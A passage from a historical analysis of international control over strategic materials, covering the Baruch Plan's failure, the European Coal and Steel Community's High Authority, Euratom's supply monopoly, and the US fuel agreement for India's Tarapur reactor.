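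India objected to international ownership for a different reason. Its delegate, Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit, was willing to approve the majority plan "in substance". But according to the account from the National Library of New Zealand, she said India could not accept international ownership of atomic raw materials while oil and other materials stayed in private hands without any international control. She thought full and free inspection, with control of production, would be enough.

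The planners singled out uranium and thorium because these materials, unlike oil, can be used to make atomic bombs, but the plan was still unfair. India, which had large thorium deposits, would have given up title to a possible source of energy while countries with oil wells kept theirs. Non-aligned states made related complaints decades later about international fuel banks.

### Explanations of the failure

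The argument over the veto took up a great deal of time, but it is probably the weakest explanation. Wallace, Dean Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought the veto irrelevant, because if a great power broke the treaty, the other members would be free to act against it, by war if necessary, whatever the Security Council's rules were. They slightly overstated the case, since only the Council could oblige every UN member to join in economic sanctions. But dropping the veto clause would not have won the Americans their treaty, because the Soviet Union would still have refused international ownership, management and licensing. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch had oversold the issue to the American public and left himself little room to compromise.

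The order of disarmament was a more serious obstacle, because it would have troubled even two honest governments. The Soviet Union made some movement on it in 1947, when it proposed that inspection of all plants making nuclear fuel should begin as soon as the convention took effect. It then accepted amendments under which governments would set up the control agency beforehand and start controls on mines and plants at the same time. By Gromyko's account, the Americans called the discussion premature. OSTI's *international control*, a history page from the US Department of Energy, describes the Baruch Plan as a dead letter by early 1947 and the later debate as token. Even if the later debate was more than token, the two sides were still far apart on who would own and run the plants.

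There is good evidence that Stalin wanted a bomb whatever happened at the UN. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe think he was fully committed to building one after August 1945 and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb. He added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either, so the remark does not show what Stalin would have done if the Americans had offered to disarm first.

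The Soviet archives suggest that Stalin took the negotiations seriously without expecting much from them. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces documents from his personal files, mostly from the last three months of 1946. In October his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, cabled him about a planned UN speech on the veto, atomic bombs and general disarmament. On 7 November, after seeing the American reaction, Molotov suggested adding an international control institution that states would create through the Security Council. The University of Maryland concludes that both men followed the Soviet position closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. Molotov's cables are at least as consistent with a government adjusting its case for an audience as with one seeking an agreement.

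The Americans were not much more committed. By the middle of 1946, in Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Many officials wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army. They also expected the United States to stay ahead for years, partly because they believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. Shane Maddock, a historian Zaidi and Dafoe cite, regards Baruch's plan as a propaganda ploy from the beginning.

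Some of the Americans may still have been sincere in proposing the authority. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the people who wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal report believed in it. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused to give up American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own. He may have meant the offer, even though Stalin was never going to meet that condition.

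Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They doubt that clearer policy or better diplomacy would have saved the Authority. The two governments' minimum terms seem to support this view. The Americans would not disarm until they could inspect the Soviet Union, which refused inspection while the Americans were still armed. A more skilful negotiator than Baruch might have found a better sequence of steps, but each step would still have exposed one side before the other.

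They also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the result, so they put more weight on how officials reasoned and behaved than on the failure of the talks. This warning is compatible with their verdict if the shock is large enough. They mention the historian Vladislav Zubok's suggestion that Stalin might have died in the autumn of 1945 and left the country to more accommodating successors. Stalin lived until March 1953, by which time the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb and the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb.

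## How did the European Coal and Steel Community control coal and steel without owning them?

While the United Nations was debating uranium, Western governments faced a similar problem with coal and steel. The Ruhr, an industrial region in western Germany, had armed the country in two world wars, but Germany's neighbours needed the region's coal and steel to rebuild. The United States, Britain and France could control the region as long as they occupied it. According to CVCE, a Luxembourg archive of documents on European integration, France insisted that no future German government should decide who owned the industry, and proposed an Allied body to regulate it.

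The *Agreement for an International Authority for the Ruhr* (1949), reached by six governments in April, set up an authority that could allocate the region's coal, coke and steel without owning or holding them. The Authority divided them between German use and export by setting minimum export amounts, and the occupying powers carried out its decisions. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had three votes each, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had one each. Most decisions needed eight of the fifteen votes. The occupying powers would cast Germany's votes at first, and even after Germany took them over, the United States, Britain and France could outvote it with their combined nine.

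This arrangement depended on the occupation. Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, write that by 1949 the United States clearly planned to create a sovereign Germany, largely free of international control. France needed an arrangement that Germany would still accept after the occupation ended. On 9 May 1950 its foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority, in a scheme that other European countries could join. War between France and Germany would become "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible", according to *The Declaration of 9 May 1950* (1950). Jean Monnet, who ran France's economic planning, was the plan's chief architect. Unlike the Ruhr Authority, the High Authority would apply the same rules to French and German industry.

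Schuman's government also had commercial motives. *The United States and the Schuman Plan* (2009) describes a series of ordinary political bargains in which France was determined to limit the competitive advantages of German heavy industry. French producers wanted German coal on good terms, while Belgian, Dutch and Italian firms wanted subsidies and time to adjust. The Dutch distrusted Monnet's independent planners and insisted on a Council of Ministers to control them. Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the treaty in Paris on 18 April 1951.

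### What the treaty gave the High Authority

The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951) let companies, some of them state-owned, keep ownership and custody of their mines and steelworks. The Community's High Authority could give binding orders directly to these companies and fine them, and national authorities had to enforce the fines without reopening the case. The High Authority's officials had the same powers to check a company's figures as the country's tax inspectors.

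The High Authority had nine members, no more than two from any one country. They served for six years and could not take instructions from governments. They also could not hold an interest in a coal or steel business during their term or for three years afterwards.

| Matter | What the High Authority could do | Part played by the Council of Ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Levy | Charge producers up to 1% of the average value of their output | Two-thirds majority for a higher rate |
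| Loans | Borrow money and lend it to coal and steel firms, or guarantee their loans | None for ordinary loans to these firms |
| Investment | Demand firms' plans and publish an opinion on them | None |
| Cartels and mergers | Ban cartels, approve or refuse mergers, break up illegal ones | None in individual cases |
| Prices | Require published price lists and set maximum prices, or minimum prices in a crisis | Consultation only |
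| Glut | Limit each firm's output in a "manifest crisis" | Consent required |
| Shortage | Share supplies among countries if ministers cannot agree how to do it | First chance to set priorities, by unanimous vote |

The High Authority's opinion on an investment project was normally only advice. It became binding if the High Authority found that the project depended on subsidies or discrimination that the treaty prohibited. The firm could then go ahead only with its own money. This would constrain a large steelworks that needed bank loans, but might not affect a small one with a rich owner.

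In a shortage, a deadlock among ministers gave the High Authority more power. If they could not agree unanimously on priorities, it would divide coal and steel among the member states according to their consumption and exports, regardless of where the coal and steel were produced. Each government would then distribute its country's share. In a glut, a deadlock usually meant that nothing happened, because the High Authority could not impose production quotas without the ministers' consent. These rules reflect the negotiators' main worry, which was scarcity.

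### Ministers, judges and parliamentarians

The Council's ordinary form of consent required the votes of four of the six governments, including at least one whose country produced a fifth or more of the Community's coal and steel by value. Only France and Germany produced that much, so they could block a proposal together, but neither could do so alone. When the vote split three to three, a proposal passed only if both countries supported it and the High Authority maintained it after a second reading.

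The Assembly consisted of 78 delegates from national parliaments. It could force all nine members of the High Authority to resign by a two-thirds vote on the Authority's annual report. It could not overturn individual decisions, so its main power was too drastic for most disputes. The treaty still provided much firmer supervision than the consultants of 1946 had outlined for the Atomic Development Authority.

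The Court of Justice could annul a High Authority decision if the High Authority had broken the treaty, ignored required procedures, or exceeded or misused its powers. The Court generally could not review the High Authority's assessment of economic conditions. Governments could challenge any decision, while companies could challenge decisions addressed to them and general rules that they thought involved an abuse of power against them.

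Companies had to publish their prices so that they could not quietly charge foreign buyers more. The High Authority's *Decision No 30-53 of 2 May 1953* (1953) prohibited sellers from charging more or less than their published prices, but many did so anyway. In January 1954 the High Authority, with Monnet as its president, decided to tolerate an average deviation of up to 2.5% without a new price list, which became known as the Monnet margin. The French and Italian governments sued, and in December 1954 the Court's first judgment went against the High Authority.

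The treaty required companies to publish prices to the extent and in the manner that the High Authority prescribed. In *France v ECSC High Authority* (1954), the European Court of Justice held that this wording let the High Authority settle only the details of publication, and that it could not allow sales at unpublished prices. Under the treaty, companies had to publish exact prices before any sale, and allowing an average deviation from those prices would have authorised sellers to disregard their own lists.

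The ruling was narrow. The judges confirmed that the High Authority could demand information from companies to police their prices. In the companion case, *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Italian Republic v High Authority* (1954), they annulled only the article containing the tolerance and rejected Italy's other claims. But this left the High Authority with a rule it had already failed to enforce. Alter and Steinberg find it ironic that only the High Authority was really held to the Community's rules.

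Governments bypassed the rules too. France kept control of domestic steel prices in violation of the treaty, and Italy kept special exceptions beyond the five years it had negotiated. By 1958 Germany had abandoned the break-up of its concentrated industry. The Court ruled in 1961 that a German bonus for miners was an illegal subsidy, but Germany did not repeal it until 1964. The High Authority could withhold money from a disobedient state or let other members retaliate, but only with the consent of two-thirds of the Council. Governments protecting their own steelworks had little reason to punish another member for doing the same.

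### The coal glut of 1958 and 1959

The treaty was designed for a shortage that never came. Steel sold easily in the 1950s but was not critically scarce, and American coking coal became cheap and plentiful. By 1958 the Community had too much coal, because customers were switching to oil and lower transatlantic freight rates had made American coal even cheaper. Paul Finet, by then the High Authority's president, reported that pithead stocks had risen from 7 million tonnes in 1957 to 22 million in 1958.

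The High Authority asked the Council to declare a manifest crisis so that it could limit production and imports. On 14 May 1959, France, Germany and Italy voted against, while Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted in favour. In *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan* (Le Monde, 1959), Laybourn noted that the plan would have passed if only one of the two big producers, France and Germany, had opposed it. Italy's support would have given the plan four of the six votes, but under the treaty the majority had to include France or Germany.

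The opponents had different reasons. Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, the French minister who chaired the meeting, said most governments did not consider the crisis widespread and expected it to ease soon. He thought it wrong for a supranational body to restrict the output of individual companies. Time's *Western Europe Old Habits* reports that Ludwig Erhard, the German economics minister, preferred tariffs on outside coal, including $4.76 a ton on American coal, and higher taxes on other fuels. Italy wanted to keep buying cheap American coal. The French complained that cutting their output to help Belgium would mean "exporting unemployment into France".

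CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* (1997) says that all six governments opposed direct intervention by the High Authority, which is hard to reconcile with the three votes in favour. Belgium certainly wanted help, as its minister threatened to separate the Belgian coal market from the Community's if the Council did nothing. According to Time, however, Belgium had largely ignored earlier pleas to modernise its mines and close the weakest.

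That evening the Council agreed to a smaller package. Aid for partly unemployed Belgian miners rose from $2 million to $5 million, enough to pay them an extra 20% of their previous wages until September. Belgium could also subsidise its coal, and the High Authority would help pay the labour costs of closing pits. The Council could still reach decisions, but by refusing the first plan it had denied the High Authority its main means of dealing with the glut. The High Authority could still have set minimum prices by consulting the Council, without needing its approval, but without limits on imports these would probably have driven more customers to American coal and oil.

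Jeanneney's forecast proved wrong, because coal consumption kept falling through the 1960s. The High Authority's plan might not have worked much better. Quotas can share out the losses from a temporary slump, but if customers are leaving for good, quotas may keep bad mines open longer. Alter and Steinberg call the refusal, in some ways, the Community's "death knell", since it showed that the High Authority could neither enforce its rules nor make itself useful in a Europe-wide crisis.

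### Steel quotas in the 1980s

In 1967, before the High Authority had used its crisis powers, the member states merged it with the executives of the European Economic Community and Euratom, which the same six states had founded. The resulting European Commission inherited the High Authority's powers over coal and steel. The Treaty of Paris remained in force, so the Commission could still impose production quotas when the steel market collapsed.

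World demand for steel fell from 1974, just as developing countries were building steel industries. Prices inside the Community dropped by 40% in the first year, and export prices by 50%. Companies had already paid most of the cost of their large steelworks, so each could gain by producing another tonne even when every extra tonne lowered the price for everyone. The Commission first tried monitoring, recommended prices and voluntary quotas, which it negotiated with Eurofer, an association of steelmakers. Small, efficient mills around Brescia in Italy refused to cooperate, as did some French and German companies. Others gave secret rebates or delivered more than the agreed amount, supposedly by accident. The Commission fined about twenty firms in 1978 and 1979 for breaking the price rules.

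At the start of the 1980s, after American accusations that Europe was selling steel below cost and another price war, the Council finally declared a manifest crisis. Compulsory quotas covered about 80% of steel products. The original treaty allowed fines of up to the full value of what a company produced above its quota. Germany, which alone had opposed compulsory quotas, accepted them in return for a programme to phase out state aid to steelmakers.

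Alter and Steinberg give several reasons why governments accepted in steel what they had refused in coal. Governments now agreed that the lost demand would not return, and years of expensive national rescues had failed. They could also blame unelected officials in Brussels for closures. Finally, the treaty was due to expire in 2002, so governments could give the Commission strong powers without expecting it to keep them permanently.

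Even compulsory quotas did not make governments and companies comply. France nationalised its steel industry to rescue it, and Italy heavily subsidised its state-owned mills, while the Community was trying to limit subsidies. The economist Kent Jones, whom Alter and Steinberg cite, thinks cheating on prices stopped only when higher input costs made the official prices profitable. Still, the Community used this period to close large plants and retrain or compensate workers, and most of the intervention ended in 1986. It is hard to say how much the industry would have shrunk anyway, because companies could not have sold all that steel at a profit.

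When steel slumped again in the early 1990s, companies in several countries asked for help, but governments refused to revive the crisis powers. The Commission announced in 1991 that it would let the treaty expire. The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* expired on 23 July 2002, fifty years after it took effect, and coal and steel then came under the ordinary rules of the European single market.

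### Did the Community prevent a war?

The High Authority's powers under the treaty were too weak to support the claim that war would become "materially impossible". A German government that decided to make tanks would have had the steelworks on its own territory, watched by its own police. The High Authority could have fined the steelmakers, but German officials would have had to collect the money. The High Authority had no guards, no stockpiles and no authority over arms factories. At most, its access to investment plans and production figures might have given the other members some warning.

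Other developments made a Franco-German war unlikely even without the High Authority. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, and American troops stayed in West Germany, which joined the alliance in 1955. Both countries feared the Soviet Union. Rapid economic growth also made the old struggle over coal less important, and Alter and Steinberg judge that German industry could not have dominated the European market in the 1950s. Peace continued after 1959, when the High Authority had lost much of its influence, so peace cannot have depended on close supervision of mines and steelworks.

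The strongest argument for the Community is the political settlement of the early 1950s. The historian John Gillingham, quoted by Alter and Steinberg, found that its economic impact was slight and that few of its policies had any demonstrable effect. He nevertheless credits Schuman's plan with ending the contest for domination of heavy industry that had wrecked every large attempt to reorganise Europe since 1918. The plan let France accept German recovery because French ministers and officials would have a say in how the Ruhr was run. Germany could accept the plan more easily than the Ruhr Authority because it gave Germany an equal say over French industry.

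An American guarantee might have reassured France without any such bargain, but it would not necessarily have reconciled France and Germany. Greece and Turkey were both in the Atlantic alliance when they came close to war over Cyprus in 1974. Leucht (2008) finds that transatlantic policy networks helped shape the Treaty of Paris itself, so the American and European contributions are hard to separate. The Community probably made reconciliation easier, while American protection made it less risky for France to try. France and Germany got the alliance, the economic boom and the Community within a few years of one another, so we cannot tell from their history alone whether the peace would have lasted if any one of the three had been missing.

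## What became of Euratom's monopoly over nuclear fuel?

The six governments that had let the High Authority regulate coal and steel went further with nuclear fuel. Under the treaty they signed in Rome in March 1957, Euratom would own the enriched uranium and plutonium in their civil industries, and only its Supply Agency could contract for nuclear fuel. Both powers are still law, but in practice power companies find their own suppliers and negotiate prices before the Agency signs the contracts.

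### Two layers of control

Chapter 6 of the treaty, as published by EUR-Lex, describes how the Agency was supposed to use its right of option and its exclusive right to make contracts. Users tell the Agency how much material they want, from where and at what price, and producers tell it what they can offer. The Agency passes this information to all users, sets a deadline for orders, and announces the terms on which it can fill them. Balancing supply and demand in this way should determine the price. The Agency must fill every order unless a legal or material obstacle prevents it. It may choose the country of origin, but only if the user gets terms at least as good as those in the order.

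Under Chapter 8 of the Euratom treaty (EUR-Lex), the Community owns special fissile material that its members produce or import and that comes under Euratom's safeguards (its accounting and inspections). Anyone who has properly acquired such material has an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to the treaty's other obligations. A power company can therefore own natural uranium outright, have it enriched, and get back fuel that the Community owns but the company may burn.

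This is much less than ownership usually means. A producer keeps possession of the material it makes and may use it for its own needs, pass some to directly connected companies, or store it with the Agency's permission. The main restriction is that it cannot sell the material abroad by itself, since exports must go through the Agency and need the Commission's authorisation.

The Community also does not own material that foreign customers send in for processing and then take back. *Uranium enrichment comes within "processing" under Euratom Treaty*, a notice in Times Higher Education (2006), reports a Court of Justice ruling that enrichment counts as processing, in a dispute involving a Brazilian nuclear company, Siemens, a Swiss bank and a Texan utility. If the Court had decided otherwise, a foreign customer's uranium could have become Community property while it was in the plant.

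The arrangement made so little practical difference that even ministers could be unsure of it. Britain's energy minister, Tony Benn, told Parliament in the late 1970s, several years after the country joined Euratom, that he was anxious that someone might interpret the treaty to make all special fissile material the property of the "Euratom Agency". In Hansard's *Euratom Treaty*, he warns that this would have very serious consequences. Since 1957, the treaty had already made such material the property of the Community, though not of the Agency, where it was civil and under safeguards.

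American law combined the powers over ownership and supply contracts differently. In 1958, the US government owned all special nuclear material, but private companies could make supply contracts for it among themselves (Brush, *Permanence of Powers*, 1973).

### A French proposal

France was the main advocate of the monopoly. Its delegates argued that a single supplier would give every member free and equal access to fissile material and keep effective control over its use. Without such control, they said, the Americans would refuse to cooperate or impose controls of their own. CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials* concludes that France mostly wanted to stop Germany from developing an independent atomic industry and to get enough cheap material for its own plants.

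In December 1956 the French delegation asked for preferential supplies for ten years, which was hard to reconcile with its argument about discrimination. The Germans, who wanted to promote their own industry, objected. Ludwig Erhard, the economics minister, openly opposed Euratom altogether. According to an account quoted by Dörte Fouquet, Germany would not accept Euratom without a general common market.

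The French replied that ownership and monopoly were not negotiable, but they offered three exceptions. A member could buy from outside if the Community's supplies were too small, too expensive, or on different terms from those of the world market. The first two exceptions survive in substance in the treaty's clause on direct contracts. The dispute over ownership lasted until heads of government met in Paris on 19 and 20 February 1957 and limited the Community's title to special fissile material. Germany avoided Community ownership of ore and natural uranium, and France preserved the Community's monopoly on contracts, although France was later the first member to defy it.

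### The simplified procedure

The negotiators had expected uranium to be scarce, but a surplus of natural uranium appeared on the world market. The United States also began exporting enriched uranium for civil use, with a supply agreement for Euratom from November 1958. By the time the Agency opened on 1 June 1960, its rules already let buyers avoid the central exchange.

Under this simplified procedure, a buyer of natural uranium or thorium negotiated directly with its chosen supplier, within general conditions set by the Agency, and then sent the Agency the contract. If the Agency did not object within eight days, the law treated it as having concluded the contract itself. Without this step, the contract was void.

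The Agency amended these rules in 1975 and replaced them in 2021. The parties now sign first and submit the contract within ten working days. The Euratom Supply Agency explains that it then has ten working days to sign or refuse, unless it needs more information. It must give reasons if it refuses or imposes conditions. Enriched uranium and plutonium go through the same procedure, and any amendment to a contract needs a new signature.

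The simplified procedure reversed the order set out in Chapter 6. The Agency was meant to collect everyone's needs before anyone had a contract, so that it could compare them and share out supplies. Instead, it sees signed contracts one at a time and has to find a reason to stop each one it objects to.

### France challenges the monopoly

Under the treaty, the Council of Ministers could confirm Chapter 6 unchanged after seven years. Otherwise, it was to adopt new rules by unanimous vote. The seven years ended on 31 December 1964. The Commission had proposed amendments a month earlier, but the Council neither confirmed the old rules nor agreed on new ones.

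France concluded that the chapter had lapsed. In his advice to the Court's judges, *Opinion of Mr advocate-general Roemer*, Advocate General Roemer (1971) recounts that in November 1965 the French government told its companies that the rules no longer applied. The French Atomic Energy Commission then traded without the Agency. It imported 3,555 kilograms of slightly enriched uranium from Germany and plutonium from Canada and Italy, and supplied about two tonnes of enriched uranium to an Italian nuclear agency.

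The European Commission learned of these deals, mostly in 1968, from the reports of safeguards inspectors, whose job was to detect diversion. The Agency had not noticed that it was being bypassed. The Commission wrote to France in April 1969 and sued it in March 1971.

The European Court of Justice's *Case 7/71* (1971) records a long argument over whether the monopoly had ever worked. France said the Agency had never bought natural uranium jointly for several users and had never rejected a contract under the simplified procedure. For enriched uranium, the only important seller was the US Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted to know the user and purpose of each purchase, so the Agency could not combine orders. France also accused the Agency of letting users sign contracts for 20 to 25 years that rapidly used up the American quota. It said one member state had arranged to buy uranium for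 a stockpile, and the Agency had not told other users who might have wanted to do the same.

The Commission replied that users had never asked for more than the American quota allowed, and that the joint agreement had got them good terms. It also thought joint buying strengthened Europe's position against an American monopoly. France had preferred to build its own enrichment plant, some years before it set up the enrichment company Eurodif with foreign partners.

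On 14 December 1971 the Court decided in the Commission's favour on the main point. It held that the members had transferred powers to a Community of unlimited duration and could take them back only through an express provision of the treaty. The Council's failure to act did not return those powers, so the old rules stayed in force until it made a decision. The judges accepted that the Agency had not established a market price for special fissile material, but thought its involvement had helped guarantee equal access to American supplies. They also held that market conditions could not make a binding rule optional.

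Brush reports Roemer's finding that the German and Dutch versions of the treaty clearly kept the chapter in force, while the French and Italian versions were less clear. The Court therefore relied heavily on the treaty's purpose. The judgment strongly protected the Agency's powers on paper, but it only declared France in breach over the contracts and ordered it to pay costs. The judges dismissed a further complaint, about missing annual reports, for lack of evidence.

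The ministers never finished the review. Roemer wrote in November 1971 that the end of the negotiations was not in sight, and Brush found two years later that the Council had adopted no amendment. The treaty still contains the old rules and the provision for confirming them after seven years, so rules that the Court called temporary have now lasted for more than sixty years.

France had explained this to the Court by suggesting that several governments found the uncertainty convenient, because it spared them from planning long-term supplies in normal times and still let them confirm the monopoly in a crisis. France meant this as a criticism, but it also describes how a reserve power works.

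### Four hundred tonnes of cheap uranium

The Agency showed in the 1990s that it could still refuse a contract. In November 1993 Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems, the operator of a German nuclear power station, submitted a contract to buy 400 tonnes of natural uranium from British Nuclear Fuels. The price was low and the contract did not name a country of origin, so the Agency asked where the uranium would come from. British Nuclear Fuels answered that it would come from the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics, and probably from Russia. On 6 January 1994 the Agency signed the contract on condition that none of the uranium came from the CIS, directly or indirectly.

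Lippe-Ems appealed to the European Commission, whose *Commission Decision of 21 February 1994* (1994) sets out the Agency's reasons. The Agency wanted to limit the CIS to about 20 to 25% of deliveries so that the Community would not depend too heavily on it. It also wanted prices that reflected production costs, because a 1990 trade agreement with the Soviet Union required market-related prices. It argued too that signing unconditionally would give Lippe-Ems a privileged position over other users, which the treaty prohibits.

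One company's cheap contract could leave less CIS uranium for other buyers. Suppose ten power companies each need 400 tonnes, and the Agency limits CIS uranium to 25% of the total, or 1,000 tonnes. If one company gets all of its 400 tonnes from the CIS, the other nine have 600 tonnes to share, about 17% of their needs. The first company then has much cheaper fuel than its competitors, although everyone benefits from a market that depends less on CIS uranium.

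Lippe-Ems argued that the Agency's role was "quasi notarial", so the Agency had to sign any contract in proper form. It said the treaty gave the Agency no authority to run a diversification policy and offered less restrictive ways to protect supplies, such as emergency stocks. It also complained that the Agency had never announced its quotas and had missed the deadline for a decision.

The Commission rejected all of this. It had already decided on 4 February that the ten working days began on 15 December, after the question about origin was answered, and ended on 6 January, so the Agency had acted on the last permitted day. In the second decision, the Commission held that the simplified procedure had made contracting easier for companies without taking away the Agency's exclusive right. The Agency could still decide whether to conclude a contract, with whom and on what terms, and it needed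 no new regulation to do so. The ban on privileged positions was a "legal obstacle" that entitled the Agency to refuse an order.

Lippe-Ems had a better case on cost and predictability. Under the treaty's clause on choosing the origin of supplies, a user must get terms at least as good as those it ordered, but Lippe-Ems said it would have to pay more for other uranium. The Commission replied that the Agency was asking for market-related prices, not excessive ones. It defended the loose range of 20 to 25% on the grounds that this let the Agency consider each contract individually, but it also meant that a buyer could not tell in advance whether its contract would be approved. The Commission pointed out that industry representatives sat on the Agency's Advisory Committee and that Lippe-Ems had attended a meeting about the policy. This gave Lippe-Ems some notice, but less than a published rule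 would have given.

The company asked the European courts to annul the decisions and award damages. It lost in the Court of First Instance in *Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems v Commission* (1997) and again on appeal to the Court of Justice in *Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems v Commission* (1999), so the Agency's condition stood. The case established that the Agency could use its signature to restrict imports, even after more than thirty years of mostly routine approvals.

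### Russian fuel since 2022

The Agency's concern about dependence on Russia became more urgent when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The table gives Russia's percentage share of deliveries to power companies in the European Union (EU).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 23 | 16 | 16 |
| Conversion | 26 | 22 | 24 |
| Enrichment | 38 | 24 | 23 |

All the figures come from the Agency, which publishes the latest ones on its *Market observatory* page. *The European Union reduces its dependency on nuclear fuel supply from Russia* (vaee) reproduces the earlier shares for uranium and conversion. Nuclear Engineering International reports the enrichment share for 2023, which was up from 30% in 2022.

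Nearly all the improvement came in 2024. In 2025 Russian deliveries grew by about 7% for natural uranium, 9% for conversion and 12% for enrichment. Russia's share of enrichment still fell slightly, because total enrichment deliveries grew by 17%. Plants inside the EU supplied 73% of that total.

CIS countries supplied 47% of the EU's natural uranium in 2025. By the measure the Agency used against Lippe-Ems, that is a much higher dependence than it was willing to allow in 1994. But about two-thirds of that uranium came from Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, and current EU policy targets only Russia.

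The companies have made more progress with finished fuel. Several EU countries have Russian-designed reactors (VVERs), which long depended on a single Russian supplier. World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation* quotes the Euratom Supply Agency's finding that by the end of 2025 every EU operator of these reactors had a contract with a non-Russian supplier. A contract doesn't mean the new fuel is already in use, but the operators have also built up stocks, which the Agency calculates would cover more than three reloads on average and at least one for every operator.

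It is hard to say how much of this the Agency caused. The Euratom Supply Agency's *ESA Annual Report 2024* (2025) credits "utilities and other market actors" with the progress. The Agency collects the figures, recommends diversification and signs the replacement contracts, but the companies had their own reasons to worry about relying on Russia. The published totals don't show what they would have bought without the Agency's advice.

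The Commission has been slow to impose anything stricter. In May 2025 it promised trade measures on Russian enriched uranium, probably levies or tariffs, and limits on new Russian supply contracts that the Agency co-signs (Rinaldi, 2025, *Imported Russian uranium to face trade measures, EU Commission says*). It then postponed the proposals. Dan Jørgensen, the energy commissioner, said he first had to be sure no country would be left without secure supplies (IENE, *EU Pushes Back Proposals to Curb Reliance on Russian Nuclear Fuel*).

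De Briant (2026) reported that the measures had still not materialised by August 2026. In June, Jørgensen had promised to present a regulation on the nuclear sector by the end of the year (Agence Europe, *Dan Jørgensen announces ‘REPowerEU’ regulation for nuclear sector by end of year*, 2026). The uncertainty discourages companies from building replacement plants. Boris Schucht, who runs the enrichment company Urenco, told an interviewer quoted by Euronext that it was hard to invest when Russia had large spare capacity that "could easily come back".

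By the Commission's reasoning in 1994, the Agency could refuse new Russian contracts or attach conditions to them without waiting for a regulation, and the Commission could direct it to do so. But refusing a contract might have forced a VVER operator with no other supplier to shut down its reactor. In 1994 Lippe-Ems could buy natural uranium elsewhere in a well-supplied market, whereas conversion and enrichment prices almost tripled from February 2022 to December 2023, according to a Commission text on EU Monitor.

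The exclusive right also does not cover all of the trade. A company that sends its own uranium to Russia for enrichment and gets it back only has to notify the Agency. The Commission can stop conversion or shaping work abroad if it considers that the work would be inefficient or unsafe, or would lose material, but the treaty does not list political dependence as a reason.

A dispute at Lingen in Germany falls even further outside the Agency's powers. Mukhina (2026) reports in *EU has never sanctioned Russia's nuclear sector* that the environmental group BUND is suing to revoke a permit that lets Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, help make fuel at a plant there. The Agency's monopoly covers contracts for nuclear material, which gives it no obvious say over who helps run a fuel factory.

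### Failure or reserve power?

The Agency failed early as a central buyer for Europe. It never became the exchange described in Chapter 6, and the surplus of the 1960s removed most of the reason for one. It has a better record as a reserve power. Its exclusive right survived French defiance and decades of light use, and the Agency could still enforce it against Lippe-Ems. The right also takes few people to maintain. The European Union's *Euratom Supply Agency (ESA)* lists 17 staff, who processed 266 contracts, amendments and notifications in 2025. Routine signatures also give them a detailed picture of the market, which they would need in a crisis.

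The Euratom Supply Agency's restraint has not depended much on outside control. According to the European Union's profile of the Agency, the Commission confirmed the Agency's decisions in the few appeals against them and never used its veto. The Agency may have decided well, or the Commission may have been reluctant to overrule it. Appeals can also be slow, although the treaty gives the Commission one month to decide them. In *Empresa Nacional de Urânio SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), a Portuguese uranium producer had to sue in the European Court of Justice over the Commission's failure to rule on its complaint. According to the Agency, the Commission issued its decision in that dispute in July 1993, five months after the judgment.

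Stopping one company's cheap import was a fairly easy use of the monopoly, since the company could buy elsewhere and was less able to resist than a state with an army and an atomic energy commission. Using the monopoly in a severe shortage would be much harder, because the Agency would have to cut every order by the same proportion and France, which has more reactors than any other member, would have to accept its share. The Court can now fine a disobedient government, which it could not do in 1971, but it may not act in time. Case 7/71 took more than two and a half years from the Commission's first letter to the judgment, and most reactors need new fuel every year or two.

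## What happened when promised nuclear fuel was withheld?

Power companies in the Euratom countries could usually choose among several suppliers, while India and Iran each relied on a single arrangement for enriched uranium. India had a thirty-year agreement with the United States to fuel its power station at Tarapur, but American shipments became late and uncertain, and eventually another country took over. Iran had lent France money for an enrichment plant and owned part of Eurodif, the company that ran it, but never received any enriched uranium from the company.

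### The Tarapur agreement

The United States and India signed their agreement in August 1963, before India had built the Tarapur station. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1965), the US Atomic Energy Commission would sell India all the enriched uranium that the station's two reactors needed, up to a net total of 14,500 kilograms of uranium-235. In return, India would run the station only on American fuel and material made from it.

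India owned the fuel and had custody of it, but the United States had a say in most of what India could do with it. India could not reprocess the spent fuel in its own plants unless both governments agreed that safeguards would work there. The United States also had first option on any plutonium that India's civil programme did not need. India could hold only one full load of fuel, plus whatever both governments thought necessary to keep the station running efficiently. Because India had only one permitted supplier and a small reserve, Tarapur would soon lose output if a shipment came late.

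India promised not to use the material for atomic weapons or any other military purpose. An agreement between the IAEA, India and the United States put the station under IAEA safeguards from January 1971.

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, not from Tarapur, but the United States had provided heavy water for that reactor. Sarkar (2019) writes in *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”* that by the summer of 1976 the Ford administration could no longer deny that India might have used American material in the test.

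### The 1978 Act

Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978. To keep getting American nuclear exports, countries that the law did not count as nuclear-weapon states would have to accept "full-scope safeguards", meaning IAEA inspection of all their peaceful nuclear facilities. India let inspectors into Tarapur but refused them access to most of its other plants.

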